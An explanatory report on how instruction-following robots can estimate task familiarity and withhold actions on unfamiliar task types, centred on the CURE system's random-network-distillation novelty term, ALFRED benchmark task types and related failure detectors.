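# Detecting unfamiliar task types in robots that follow instructions, and withholding the action

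## Task types, familiarity and withheld actions

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions learn from examples of particular kinds of task, and people then ask them to do other kinds. Suppose a household robot has learned only to fetch objects and put them where its owner wants them, and the owner tells it to heat a potato. The robot can find the potato and pick it up, but none of its training examples involved an appliance or required heating an object. If it tries anyway, it might carry the potato to the counter and stop there, or set it on a burner. It could instead withhold the action, meaning that it does not start the task but stays still, says why, or asks for help.

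Withholding an action lets the owner correct the robot before it makes a mistake, which matters because some mistakes can't be undone. To withhold at the right moments, the robot needs an estimate of how closely an instruction, with its scene and plan, resembles the tasks in its training data. That resemblance is called task familiarity, and a number that estimates it is a familiarity signal. Some systems instead compute a novelty score, which rises as the task becomes less familiar. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system named CURE that has a separate term for familiarity.

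### Planners and policies

Where such a signal can be added depends on how the robot turns words into motion, and two designs dominate. In one, a language model acts as a planner. It receives the instruction and a description of the scene, then writes a list of steps. Other software carries out each step, often by calling a ready-made skill such as "pick up". In an example from Yin and colleagues, a person asks for something to drink, the scene contains a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, and the plan is to hand over the Coke. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 appears to use this design, since *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists tool orchestration among the model's main advances.

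The other design is the vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a single model that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest VLA policy.

A planner produces a written plan before the robot moves, so a second program can first examine the plan and the model's internal features. The plan may still be flawed, because language models sometimes call for actions the robot cannot perform or objects that are not in the room. A VLA policy turns an instruction directly into movement, with no pause for inspection unless someone adds one. A familiarity signal therefore has to come from the policy's own internal features or from a separate model placed in front of it.

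### What heating adds to fetching

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) sorts household chores into seven task types, which later work on novel tasks has reused. The benchmark is set in 120 simulated rooms and has 8,055 demonstrations, averaging 50 steps each, with 25,743 English instructions that crowd workers wrote to describe them. In Pick & Place, the simplest type, the robot picks up an object and puts it somewhere. Pick Two & Place repeats this with a second object of the same class. In Stack & Place, the robot puts an object into a container and then moves both. In Clean & Place, Heat & Place and Cool & Place, it cleans the object in the sink, heats it in the microwave or cools it in the refrigerator before placing it. In Examine in Light, the robot takes an object to a lamp and switches the lamp on.

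Heat & Place requires more than Pick & Place. The robot must pick up the object, put it in the microwave, turn the microwave on, take the object out and then carry it to its destination. It has to operate an appliance and change the object's state as well as its location. The order also matters, since running the microwave before the object is inside doesn't heat it. An ALFRED agent chooses among 13 actions: five for moving and looking around, seven for handling objects (pick up, put, open, close, toggle on, toggle off, slice) and one for stopping. None of these is specific to heating, since drawers also open and lamps also switch on. A robot that knows only how to fetch objects doesn't know that these actions, in this order, heat an object.

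Heating an object is not hard once a model has learned it. Shridhar and colleagues tested a baseline network on single parts of a task, after moving it along the expert's path to where each part began. It scored 85% on heating in familiar rooms and 89% in new ones, because microwaves look much alike across kitchens. It scored 32% on picking things up in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones. A familiarity signal estimates how new a task is, which is different from how hard it is.

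ALFRED's scoring gives no credit for withholding an action. The task "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is heated, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the heated one. An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four and earns 50% on the partial-credit measure. An agent that recognised the task as beyond it and stood still would earn nothing. This is reasonable for a benchmark of competence, but tuning a robot to such scores encourages it to attempt tasks even when it should withhold the action.

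### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers use "unseen" and "novel" to mean very different things. It helps to distinguish four cases for a robot that has learned to put an apple on a table.

| What is new | Example | What a competent operator would do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Set the apple down on the table" | Nothing |
| Object | "Put the mango on the table" | Adjust the grip |
| Room | The old instruction, in a kitchen the robot has never entered | Take another route; handle the apple the same way |
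| Task type | "Heat the apple" | Almost everything after the pick-up |

The right-hand column follows a test from Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. They class a change to a task as behavioural if an expert at the task would have to act differently. They also divide changes more finely along 22 axes, with separate axes for rephrased instructions, changed scenery, new objects and new action verbs ("pick bottle" becoming "rotate bottle"). In their 885 trials of three openly available VLA policies on a real robot arm, purely visual changes were generally easier for the policies than changes that required new behaviour, except for moved cameras.

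Rewording an instruction without changing the correct behaviour also caused many failures, which complicates the table. An expert would not consider new wording a significant novelty, but it can be enough to make these policies fail at the task, so a detector that reacts to odd phrasing is not necessarily wrong.

ALFRED's best-known split tests robots in new rooms. The benchmark divides its validation and test data into "seen" and "unseen" parts, and the unseen parts use 4 and 8 rooms, respectively, that are not among the 108 training rooms. All seven task types remain in the training data. The 2019 baseline completed 4.0% of test tasks in seen rooms and 0.4% in unseen ones. In *ESCAPE*, Qian, He and colleagues (2026) reached 65.09% and 60.79% with a system that keeps a spatial memory of the room. Their robot's success rate is about four percentage points lower in unseen rooms, but this difference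 doesn't measure how well a robot handles a task type missing from its training, such as heating an object.

### Holding out whole task types

Testing how a robot handles a new task type requires removing that type from its training data. Corona, Fried and colleagues noticed that every evaluation task in ALFRED follows a sequence of subgoals that also occurs in training. In *Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following* (2020), they therefore removed one of ALFRED's seven task types, Pick Two & Place, from the training data and tested on it, and did the same with Stack & Place.

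They compared the single network of the original ALFRED baseline with a network of eight modules, one for each type of subgoal (go to, pick up, put, heat and so on). In the modular network, a controller read the instruction, split it into segments and chose a module for each. They hoped that parts learned separately would recombine more easily.

To some extent they did. Tested on one subgoal at a time, in known rooms, the modular network averaged 37% on the held-out Pick Two & Place tasks against 29% for the single network. In new rooms it was 24% against 13%. Over whole tasks the picture was bleak for both:

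| Share of subgoals completed over whole tasks | Single network | Modular network |
|---|---|---|
| Known task types, known rooms | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Known task types, new rooms | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Pick Two & Place held out, known rooms | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Stack & Place held out, known rooms | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Neither network completed any subgoals when both the task type and the room were new. In these results, a new task type reduced performance far more than a new room did. Some of the drop must come from some tasks being harder, though. Shridhar and colleagues trained on all seven types, and their best model still finished under 1% of Pick Two & Place and Stack & Place tasks in known rooms, compared with 7% of Pick & Place tasks.

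Corona and colleagues chose their two task types because every subgoal in them also appears elsewhere in training, usually in a different sequence. The design therefore tests whether a network can recombine familiar subgoals. The potato task is harder because a robot that has only fetched and placed objects has no heating subgoal to rearrange, and a modular network trained on its data would have no heating module for the controller to call. Neither network could decline an instruction, so both acted on every one, including those they went on to fail.

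Newer policies do better on new tasks but still often fail. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) is a benchmark study with 18 training tasks and 23 unseen ones, ten of which share neither objects nor motions with the training set. No existing VLA model generalised effectively to the unseen tasks, and the study's own new method averaged 30.1% success. In *Zero-WAM*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed the robot a video of a person doing the task and reached 47.0% success on seven held-out simulated tasks, compared with about 17.5% for the strongest comparable system.

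What counts as a new task type is partly a matter of convention. ALFRED lists heating and cooling as separate types, although their steps differ only in whether the robot uses a microwave or a refrigerator. When sorting their training data, Zhou and colleagues count each pairing of an action with an object as its own task, so heating an apple and heating a potato would be two tasks. In this report, a task type is a class of instructions that call for the same kind of action, whatever the object or room. A task type is novel if it has no examples in the training data of the robot or of its familiarity detector.

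### Uncertainty, thresholds and two ways to be wrong

Unfamiliarity is only one reason to doubt a plan. Yin and colleagues separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model hasn't learned or hasn't been told, from intrinsic uncertainty, which remains even when the plan is good because the world may make it fail. For example, a potato can slip out of the gripper even if the robot has heated many potatoes before. Yin and colleagues further divide epistemic uncertainty into task familiarity and task clarity. "Heat it" is unclear if there are two things on the table, but the robot can resolve this by asking one question. "Heat the potato" is clear but may still be unfamiliar, in which case new training might help but a better-worded instruction will not.

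The older literature on classifiers that may decline to answer makes a similar distinction in confusingly similar terms. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training examples, from ambiguity rejection, for regions of the input space where the model cannot recover the right answer, often no matter how much data it gets. "Ambiguity" here mostly refers to noisy outcomes and unsuitable models, so it is closer to intrinsic uncertainty than to an unclear instruction.

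A robot that withholds an action because the task is unfamiliar is using novelty rejection. Inputs unlike the data a model was trained on are called out-of-distribution, and out-of-distribution detection tries to identify them. The simplest arrangement in Hendrickx and colleagues' survey is a stand-alone filter that scores each input and passes only the sufficiently familiar ones to the model. A builder can add such a filter to an existing robot without retraining the model. However, the filter measures distance from the training data, not where the robot fails, and some distant tasks will turn out to be easy for the robot.

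The robot then compares the novelty score *s* with a threshold *t*, withholding the action if *s* exceeds *t* and starting it otherwise. Choosing *t* is difficult because usually only the training data's scores are available. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that if the detector cannot score unfamiliar inputs higher than the most unusual training example, every threshold either accepts all inputs or rejects some of the training data.

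At any threshold *t*, the detector can block a task the robot could have done or let it start one it could not. Lowering *t* makes the first error more common and the second less common. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to show this tradeoff, which is to plot the error rate against the share of inputs rejected. The curve runs from a robot that attempts every task to one that attempts none.

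The best operating point on the curve depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that a needless refusal has a loss of *W*, a failed attempt has a loss of *F*, a success has no loss, and the chance of failure is *p*. Starting has an expected loss of *p* × *F* and withholding has a loss of *W*, so the robot should start only when *p* is below *W*/*F*. If a ruined microwave is twenty times as bad as an uncooked potato, the robot should start only when the chance of failure is under 5%. A novelty score is not a probability of failure, so experiments are needed to establish how the two are related. *F* also varies from task to task, and the novelty score may not reflect this. The detector may score carrying a sponge and carrying a pan of hot oil as equally unfamiliar, although dropping the oil would be much worse.

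### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

Withholding an action because the task type is new is different from refusing a request because it is dangerous, although the robot does not act in either case. If a fetch-and-place robot is told to put a towel on a lit burner, it faces an ordinary Pick & Place task with an ordinary object. A detector that has learned to recognise task types would score the task as familiar, and the robot would carry it out and start a fire. The robot would decline the potato task, which is harmless but unfamiliar.

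To refuse an instruction to put a towel on a burner, the robot needs some model of consequences that covers what burners do to cloth, who is in the room, and perhaps what the speaker intends. Distance from the training data doesn't provide this. A demonstration or new training data can also make heating a task the robot should accept, but practice at putting towels on burners can't make that an instruction it should follow.

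## CURE: measuring how familiar a task is before the robot acts

CURE is an add-on for robots whose plans come from a language model. After the model writes a plan and before the robot moves, CURE estimates how unfamiliar the task is, how unclear the instruction is and how likely the plan is to succeed. A formula combines these estimates into one uncertainty score, and the robot can pass the tasks with the highest scores to a person. In the potato example, the unfamiliarity estimate is the one that should stop the robot. The conference version of the paper, *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, appeared at NeurIPS 2025.

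### From an instruction to a task vector

Yin and colleagues feed the instruction, a description of what the robot observes, and the planner's plan into a Llama model, one of Meta's openly available language models. They keep Llama's weights frozen, so this step doesn't change as the robot learns. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The last token's hidden state depends on all the text before it, so CURE uses it as a summary of the whole input, called the task vector *T*.

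Because the plan is part of the input, an ordinary instruction with a strange plan can also produce an unusual *T*, which is useful when the planner has made up a step. But new wording, a new object, a new room and a new task type all change *T*. CURE measures how unusual the whole vector is, and no single component represents the verb.

### Copying a random network

To do this, CURE uses random network distillation (RND), which takes two small neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change. It turns any task vector into a shorter list of numbers, which have no meaning in themselves. The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers, and its training data contain only vectors from known tasks. Training minimises the average of this loss over the known tasks:

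loss = ‖predictor(*T*) − target(*T*)‖²

After training, the two networks give nearly the same output for vectors like those in the training data. For other vectors, nothing in training has forced them to agree, so they usually don't. The remaining distance is the novelty score:

A_sim = ‖predictor(*T*) − target(*T*)‖

Yin and colleagues call A_sim the similarity component, which is misleading because it is large when the task is *unlike* the known ones.

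*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND, which trains a predictor network to copy the meaningless numbers that a fixed target network produces. To explain this choice, the paper lists four reasons a prediction can be wrong: there were too few similar training examples, the right answer is partly random, the predictor lacks the information or capacity it needs, or training failed. Only the first indicates novelty. The target network always gives the same output for the same input, and a builder can choose a predictor capable of matching it, so neither randomness nor lack of capacity causes errors. RND's prediction error therefore leaves out intrinsic uncertainty, such as the chance that the potato slips.

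Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit, keeping the total fixed, and then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of the digit rose. CURE uses high error as a reason to hold a robot back, whereas Burda and colleagues used it to encourage exploration, giving a game-playing agent a bonus for reaching screens where the predictor's error was high. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are rare, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

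RND suits this job partly because it needs only a collection of known tasks, with no failed attempts or labels. Nobody can list in advance every type of task a household robot will be asked to do, but its builders can usually say which types were in the training data.

### Ambiguity, expected success and the combined score

A second network, which Yin and colleagues call the UAN, also takes *T* as its input. It is a multi-layer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers, and it estimates the ambiguity of the instruction, A_amb, and the expected success of the plan, *p*. Both are regression outputs, which are usually trained to minimize the squared difference between the estimate and the known value, averaged over the labelled tasks. Unlike RND, the UAN therefore needs a record of how ambiguous past instructions were and how often past plans succeeded.

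CURE then computes its uncertainty score:

U = 1 − α₁(1 − α₂·A_amb)·*p* + α₃·A_sim

The builder chooses the constant weights α₁, α₂ and α₃. If the instruction is clear and the task thoroughly familiar, both A terms are near zero and, with α₁ = 1, U is about 1 − *p*, the estimated chance of failure. Ambiguity reduces how much the plan's expected success lowers U. Unfamiliarity adds to U separately, whatever the value of *p*.

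A variant named CURE-Ambiguity adds a second estimate of ambiguity. It prompts the language model to name every object and destination that would fit the instruction, and averages the resulting estimate with the UAN's. This takes longer because it requires another query to the language model.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and a network with two outputs, though real networks have far more. A robot that has learned to fetch and place objects receives two instructions, one to fetch and place an object and one to heat a potato. The weights are α₁ = 1 and α₃ = 0.5. Neither instruction is ambiguous, so A_amb = 0 for both.

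| | "Put the potato on the counter" | "Heat the potato" |
|---|---|---|
| Target network's output | (0.40, 0.10) | (0.80, −0.30) |
| Predictor's output | (0.35, 0.13) | (0.20, 0.50) |
| A_sim | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Expected success *p* | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| U | 0.13 | 0.60 |

For the heating task, the two outputs differ by 0.6 in one component and 0.8 in the other, so the distance between them is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. The score is 1 − 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60. For the fetching task, it is 1 − 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.13. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot carries out the fetching task, putting the potato on the counter, but does not start the heating task. Without the familiarity term, both tasks would score 0.10 and the robot would start both.

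The UAN could plausibly give an expected success of 0.9 to a task the robot has never learned. It has no heating tasks in its training data either, so its estimate is an extrapolation. A plan that begins by picking up a potato resembles many plans that worked, so the network may give it a similar value. The best reason for a separate familiarity term is that the success estimate is least trustworthy for the most novel tasks.

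### When predicted success outweighs novelty

The familiarity term is still only one part of a sum. Rearranging the formula gives the amount of novelty that a robot with threshold *t* will tolerate. It withholds the action when

A_sim > (*t* − 1 + α₁(1 − α₂·A_amb)·*p*) / α₃

With the invented weights, a threshold of 0.4 and a clear instruction, the limit on A_sim is 0.6 for a plan with an expected success of 0.9. The limit is 0.8 if the expected success is 1, and 0.2 if it is 0.7. So a heating task with an A_sim of 0.7 would go ahead if the UAN predicted a success of 1, but not if it predicted 0.9. In this range, the decision depends on the UAN's estimate of success, which is extrapolated.

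When A_sim is above 0.8, no value of *p* can bring the score under the threshold, so novelty alone stops the robot. The term therefore works as a veto only if A_sim exceeds *t*/α₃ for new task types. A builder who wants a strict gate could compare A_sim with a separate threshold before computing U. This would stop the confident extrapolations, but also some new tasks that the robot could have managed.

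A single score also hides the reason for withholding the action. A fetching task with the same A_sim of 0.06 and *p* of 0.9, but a completely ambiguous instruction (A_amb = 1, with α₂ = 0.6), scores about 0.67, close to the 0.60 for heating the potato. The robot should ask about the ambiguous instruction, but not about the heating task. CURE computes the terms separately, so a robot can use them to choose its response if it keeps them as well as the sum.

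Yin and colleagues use α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0.6 and α₃ = 30. They fixed α₁ and tried values of α₂ from 0.1 to 0.9 and of α₃ from 0 to 3,000. When α₃ was too small, the familiarity term had too little effect, and when it was too large, noise in that term dominated the score. With a weight of 30, an A_sim of 0.02 adds 0.6 to U, so the distances in their system must typically be tiny, or familiarity would outweigh the other terms. The value 30 is specific to their pair of networks, so anyone who rebuilds CURE with another language model or another random target should expect to retune both the weight and the threshold.

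### The kitchen and tabletop experiments

Yin and colleagues tested CURE in two settings, with tasks from KnowNo, an earlier method for deciding when a planner should ask for help. In the kitchen setting, a mobile robot has to move objects from a counter into recycling, compost or rubbish bins, or to another place on the counter. Some instructions are ambiguous, and some scenarios involve potentially unsafe actions. In the tabletop setting, a simulated arm faces three blocks and three bowls, coloured blue, green and yellow, and has to move some of them to a position relative to another object, such as the left of the blue bowl. The published correlations and p-values are consistent with a sample of about 300 tasks in each setting. The planner was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in the kitchen and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the tabletop.

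The kitchen comparison has eight baselines. Six of them are ways of getting a confidence value from the language model itself:

- The "vanilla" prompt requests an action and a confidence from 0 to 100%.
- The chain-of-thought prompt requests a step-by-step analysis first.
- Self-probing shows the model its own answer and then requests a confidence. There is also a variant listed as "self-probing-log".
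- The multi-step prompt requests a confidence for every step of the reasoning and then one for the final answer.
- The top-k prompt requests several candidate actions with a probability for each.

The other two, KnowNo and IntroPlan, use more elaborate procedures to get uncertainty estimates from a planner. The tabletop comparison leaves out IntroPlan and self-probing-log.

Yin and colleagues evaluate the uncertainty score with two measures. Spearman's rank correlation shows how well the ranking of tasks by uncertainty agrees with their ranking by success, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The second measure, taken from a curve of success rate against help rate, is closer to how a robot would use the score.

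To draw the curve, one sorts the tasks by uncertainty and gives the most uncertain ones to a person, who is assumed always to succeed. The robot does the rest. With no help, the success rate is whatever the planner manages alone, *y*. With help on every task it is 100%. If the uncertainty scores were random, the curve would be a straight line between those points, with an area of (1 + *y*)/2 under it. With perfect scores the person would get all the failing tasks first, and the curve would reach 100% at a help rate of 1 − *y*. That adds *y*(1 − *y*)/2 to the area. The published measure is the fraction of this possible gain that a method achieves:

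score = (area − (1 + *y*)/2) / (*y*(1 − *y*)/2)

In an invented case with ten tasks, the robot succeeds alone on six, and the four failures rank first, second, fourth and seventh in uncertainty. The area under the curve is 0.88. Random scores would give 0.80 and perfect ones 0.92, so the method achieves 0.08 of a possible 0.12 gain over random, or 0.67.

When every task either succeeds or fails, adding 1 to the measure and halving the result gives the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen success. In the invented case, this probability is 83%, or 20 of the 24 possible pairs.

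| | Kitchen: rank correlation | Kitchen: curve score | Tabletop: rank correlation | Tabletop: curve score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntroPlan | 0.030 | 0.005 | – | – |
| Self-probing-log | 0.181 | 0.094 | – | – |
| Self-probing | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.282 | 0.301 |
| Vanilla | 0.221 | 0.236 | 0.328 | 0.293 |
| Chain of thought | 0.247 | 0.273 | 0.312 | 0.320 |
| Top-k | 0.254 | 0.286 | 0.155 | 0.146 |
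| Multi-step | 0.247 | 0.297 | 0.161 | 0.192 |
| KnowNo | 0.336 | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| CURE without familiarity | 0.417 | 0.483 | 0.610 | 0.703 |
| CURE | 0.454 | 0.534 | 0.635 | 0.732 |
| CURE-Ambiguity | 0.466 | 0.547 | – | – |

CURE beat every baseline in both settings, and on the tabletop its curve score was about twice KnowNo's. When a failing task was paired with a successful one, CURE gave the failing task the higher uncertainty about 77% of the time in the kitchen and 87% on the tabletop, compared with 70% and 68% for KnowNo. IntroPlan's score in the kitchen was no better than chance, which Yin and colleagues suggest may be due to its high success rate without help.

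The comparison isn't entirely even, because the UAN learns from earlier data on similar tasks, while the six confidence prompts need no training. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that CURE has to be pretrained on existing datasets and fitted to a specific set of tasks. They also chose the weights in the kitchen environment using the same two measures, which may have helped the kitchen results a little. The tabletop results are better evidence on that point because they used the same weights.

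### How much the familiarity term contributed

Removing the familiarity term, A_sim, from the formula (the row "CURE without familiarity") lowers the curve score from 0.534 to 0.483 in the kitchen and from 0.732 to 0.703 on the tabletop. So the term helped in both settings, but most of CURE's lead over KnowNo came from the UAN's two estimates, which account for a little over 60% of it in the kitchen and over 90% on the tabletop.

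It's hard to say how reliable the gain from familiarity is. The published p-values test whether each method's correlation differs from zero, not whether CURE differs from CURE without familiarity. The gains are 0.037 and 0.025, while a correlation over 300 tasks has a standard error of roughly 0.05, though two scores computed on the same tasks can be compared more precisely than that. Yin and colleagues ran two variants of CURE eleven times in the kitchen and found little variation between runs, so the result is repeatable on these tasks, but a different 300 tasks could give a different gain.

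Another variant in the kitchen experiment omitted the familiarity term. It multiplied the expected success by KnowNo's confidence and used the language model's own estimate of ambiguity. Its curve score was 0.501, above CURE without familiarity and below the full system. Other measures of uncertainty may therefore provide some of what A_sim contributes on ordinary kitchen tasks.

The value of A_sim for new task types remains unclear, because all the kitchen and tabletop tasks involve moving an object from one place to another. A_sim could only pick up smaller differences, such as an unusual object or an odd combination of instruction and scene, so a detector meant for new task types can be expected to add little in these tests.

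### Heating was not part of the test

Yin and colleagues make their main claim about unfamiliar conditions in a discussion of CURE's wider effects. They write that the system continues to give high uncertainty in unseen environments, which "maintains safety but necessitates new training to improve accuracy". They present this partly as a limitation, since a robot that is always uncertain in new places is less useful. The claim is a plausible account of what RND should do. We can predict from CURE's design that it would withhold the action for "heat the potato", but neither set of results reports A_sim for a task type kept out of training, or how often a threshold on U would have stopped such a task.

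Most of the kitchen prompts limit the planner to five verbs (pick up, bring, move, open and close), none of which turns on a microwave. The planner might therefore respond to "heat the potato" with a plan to move the potato to the microwave, which reads like any other fetch-and-place plan. Llama computes *T* from an input that includes the plan, so the limited vocabulary could make the new task look more familiar than it is. The word "heat" in the instruction would make it look less familiar. The design of the system doesn't determine which effect is larger, and this is one reason to want a measurement.

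ALFRED's seven task types would allow a direct test. One could train both of CURE's networks on six types, leaving out Heat & Place, and then compare A_sim for heating tasks with A_sim for known tasks that are worded differently and set in new rooms. If reworded fetching tasks scored as high as heating tasks, no threshold on A_sim could stop the heating tasks without also stopping many fetching tasks.

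### Novel features and missing skills

RND measures how novel a task is in a language model's features, not whether the robot has the skill to do it. The score depends on how close the task's vector lies to those on which the predictor was trained, not on how many recipes Llama's training text contains. If the robot has learned to put bowls into a microwave for storage, the vector for "heat the potato" may lie near the vectors for those tasks, because the words and objects are related. The predictor would then match the target network fairly well on the heating task too, and A_sim would be small, even though the robot has never switched the microwave on.

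The opposite error, scoring a familiar task as unfamiliar, is also possible. An owner who says "spuds, counter, chop chop" wants ordinary fetching, but the phrasing is unlike anything in the training data. The planner may interpret it correctly and write the usual plan, yet A_sim could still rise because the vector also encodes the instruction's style.

A_sim doesn't reflect changes to the robot unless they appear in the text. If a worn gripper starts dropping every second potato, *T* stays the same. If engineers give the robot a reliable heating skill, heating remains unfamiliar to CURE until they add it to the predictor's training tasks. A known task on which the robot has always failed still counts as completely familiar. The formula relies on the expected success *p* to account for that case, which is reasonable because *p* comes from a network trained on outcomes.

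A standard way to estimate what a model hasn't learned is to train several copies from different random starts, called a deep ensemble, and measure how much their answers vary. This takes a lot of computation. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that RND gives the same information as an ensemble when the networks are infinitely wide. For an RND pair with *K* outputs, half the mean squared error follows the same distribution as the variance among *K* + 1 separately trained networks. The formula for that variance includes the training inputs but not the training labels, so the signal depends on which tasks were in the training data, not on whether the robot succeeded at them.

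The proof applies to an idealised limit in which networks don't learn new features during training, so it is only a guide for the small networks in a system like CURE. It does support replacing an ensemble of many networks with RND, which uses two and takes less computation. It also shows that the squared error varies less with more outputs. In the limit, its random variation relative to its average is √(2/*K*), where *K* is the number of outputs. The variation is as large as the average with two outputs, as in the worked example, and about 6% of the average with 512.

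### How reliable RND has been elsewhere

Other uses of RND have exposed weaknesses that could affect a robot, including dependence on the random starting weights. When *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (2023) used RND to judge whether a learned controller could be trusted in a given state, the range of the values depended on those weights, and in some regions the error was low even before training. Two random networks can agree by accident, and the resulting low A_sim would mark a new task as familiar. Having many outputs makes such accidents less likely. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, took a related approach and trained the predictor on a distribution of random networks. They regard inconsistent novelty values as the main limitation of the original method.

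In principle, a predictor could also learn to match the target network on every input, and then nothing would count as novel. Burda and colleagues raised this objection themselves and thought their digit experiment answered it, at least for ordinary training methods. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) nevertheless lists the gradual disappearance of the novelty signal as one of RND's two serious drawbacks, along with the need for a suitable initial network. The risk is limited for CURE as tested because the familiarity predictor is trained before use. It would grow if the familiarity model adapted in real time, as Yin and colleagues propose, because each new task would make the predictor a slightly better copy of the target, including on tasks the robot has yet to learn.

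RND also depends on how inputs enter its networks. Burda and colleagues found it crucial to put all inputs on a common scale, since a frozen random network can't adjust to its data and may otherwise give almost the same output for everything. The thousands of components of *T* need the same scaling. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data and should avoid actions missing from the record, earlier researchers had found RND too weak to pick out the unfamiliar actions. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) traced this to how the networks combined the action with the situation. After changing that, they got results comparable to those of ensembles. In CURE, Llama merges the instruction, scene and plan before RND receives them, so a better RND network can't do much if the merged vector barely reflects the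 verb.

Tests on robots have given mixed results. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) included RND among several scores for detecting failures while a robot is moving, all learned only from successful runs. The average best balanced accuracy across the scores was about 76% in simulation, compared with 50% for guessing. *SAFE* (2025) compared failure detectors that use the internal features of several VLA policies, on tasks the detectors had been trained on and tasks they had not. The version of RND it tested trained one predictor on successful runs and another on failed runs, then subtracted one error from the other.

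| Detector, average over four simulated set-ups | Tasks in the detector's training data | Tasks outside it |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 74.6% | 66.0% |
| Distance to nearest stored examples (cosine) | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Small network trained on success and failure | 81.4% | 78.0% |

Like the pair probabilities for CURE, these percentages measure how often the detector gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one. RND did worse than measuring the distance to stored examples. With one policy, OpenVLA, it scored 46.9% on new tasks, slightly below chance. This is probably because all runs of a new task are unfamiliar, including the successful ones, so novelty is a poor way to tell failures from successes. Detecting failed runs is different from spotting a new task before it starts, but the result suggests that plain distances between task vectors are worth trying before settling on RND for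 a system like CURE.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, object that detectors based on novelty alone respond to any new situation, even one the robot's policy can handle. Their system, FIPER, runs RND on the policy's features while the robot moves and also measures how uncertain the policy's next actions are. It raises an alarm only if both values stay high for a short period. This reduces false alarms but misses cases where the robot is confidently wrong in a new situation. In the worked example, a rule of this kind would let the heating task start because its expected success is 0.9. CURE's sum allows novelty alone to stop the robot. This can cause unnecessary stops, but it is the better choice when a wrong action could start a fire, provided that A_sim really is high for heating.

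Unlike CURE, FIPER has a principled way to set its thresholds. Römer and colleagues record both values over a small set of successful runs and set each threshold so that only a chosen share of such runs would cross it. This method, conformal prediction, limits the rate of false alarms as long as new runs resemble the recorded ones. Yin and colleagues say that their uncertainty score still needs a calibration step to match actual success rates. The same procedure could set a limit on A_sim from known tasks, so that the robot needlessly withholds action on, say, 5% of them. Estimating how many heating tasks would fall under the limit would require data from tasks the robot hasn't learned.

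## The safety argument for withholding unfamiliar actions, tested on heating

The argument for withholding unfamiliar actions has four premises:

1. A robot is less likely to succeed at a type of task it has never learned.
2. The robot's own estimate of success is least reliable there, because it has no past outcomes of that type to learn from. This is the gap that CURE's separate familiarity term should fill.
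3. Nobody can undo some failures, such as fires and burns.
4. Holding still usually costs little. The owner waits, answers a question or heats the potato without the robot.

If all four hold, a robot facing a new type of task should risk the mistake that people can correct. If it wrongly leaves a potato cold, someone can still microwave it ten minutes later, but no one can undo a kitchen fire.

The safety argument depends on how often failure leads to harm, which varies a great deal from task to task. None of its premises is that unfamiliar tasks are dangerous. The first premise is about success, and most failures are harmless. For example, the potato may end up cold on the counter or on the floor.

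### Knowing how, as a condition for obeying

The idea is older than language-model planners. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts a command to do X. The first is that the robot knows how to do X. The others are that it is physically able to do X, that it can do X now given its other goals, that its role obliges it to obey this speaker, and that doing X would violate no norm.

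Briggs and Scheutz's robot checks these conditions in order. Once it has inferred that a person wants X, it searches for a stored script or plan that achieves X. If it finds none, it replies, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that." If it finds one, it goes on to consider obligation and safety. The search gives a definite yes or no. A learned policy has no list of scripts to search, so a familiarity signal has to estimate whether the policy has learned to do X.

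A separate rule lets the robot decline an unsafe goal, meaning one that could possibly harm any agent, including the robot itself. In the demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot had a script for walking, so the command passed the first check, but its sonar detected no support ahead and it declined. When told again, it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked on the next command.

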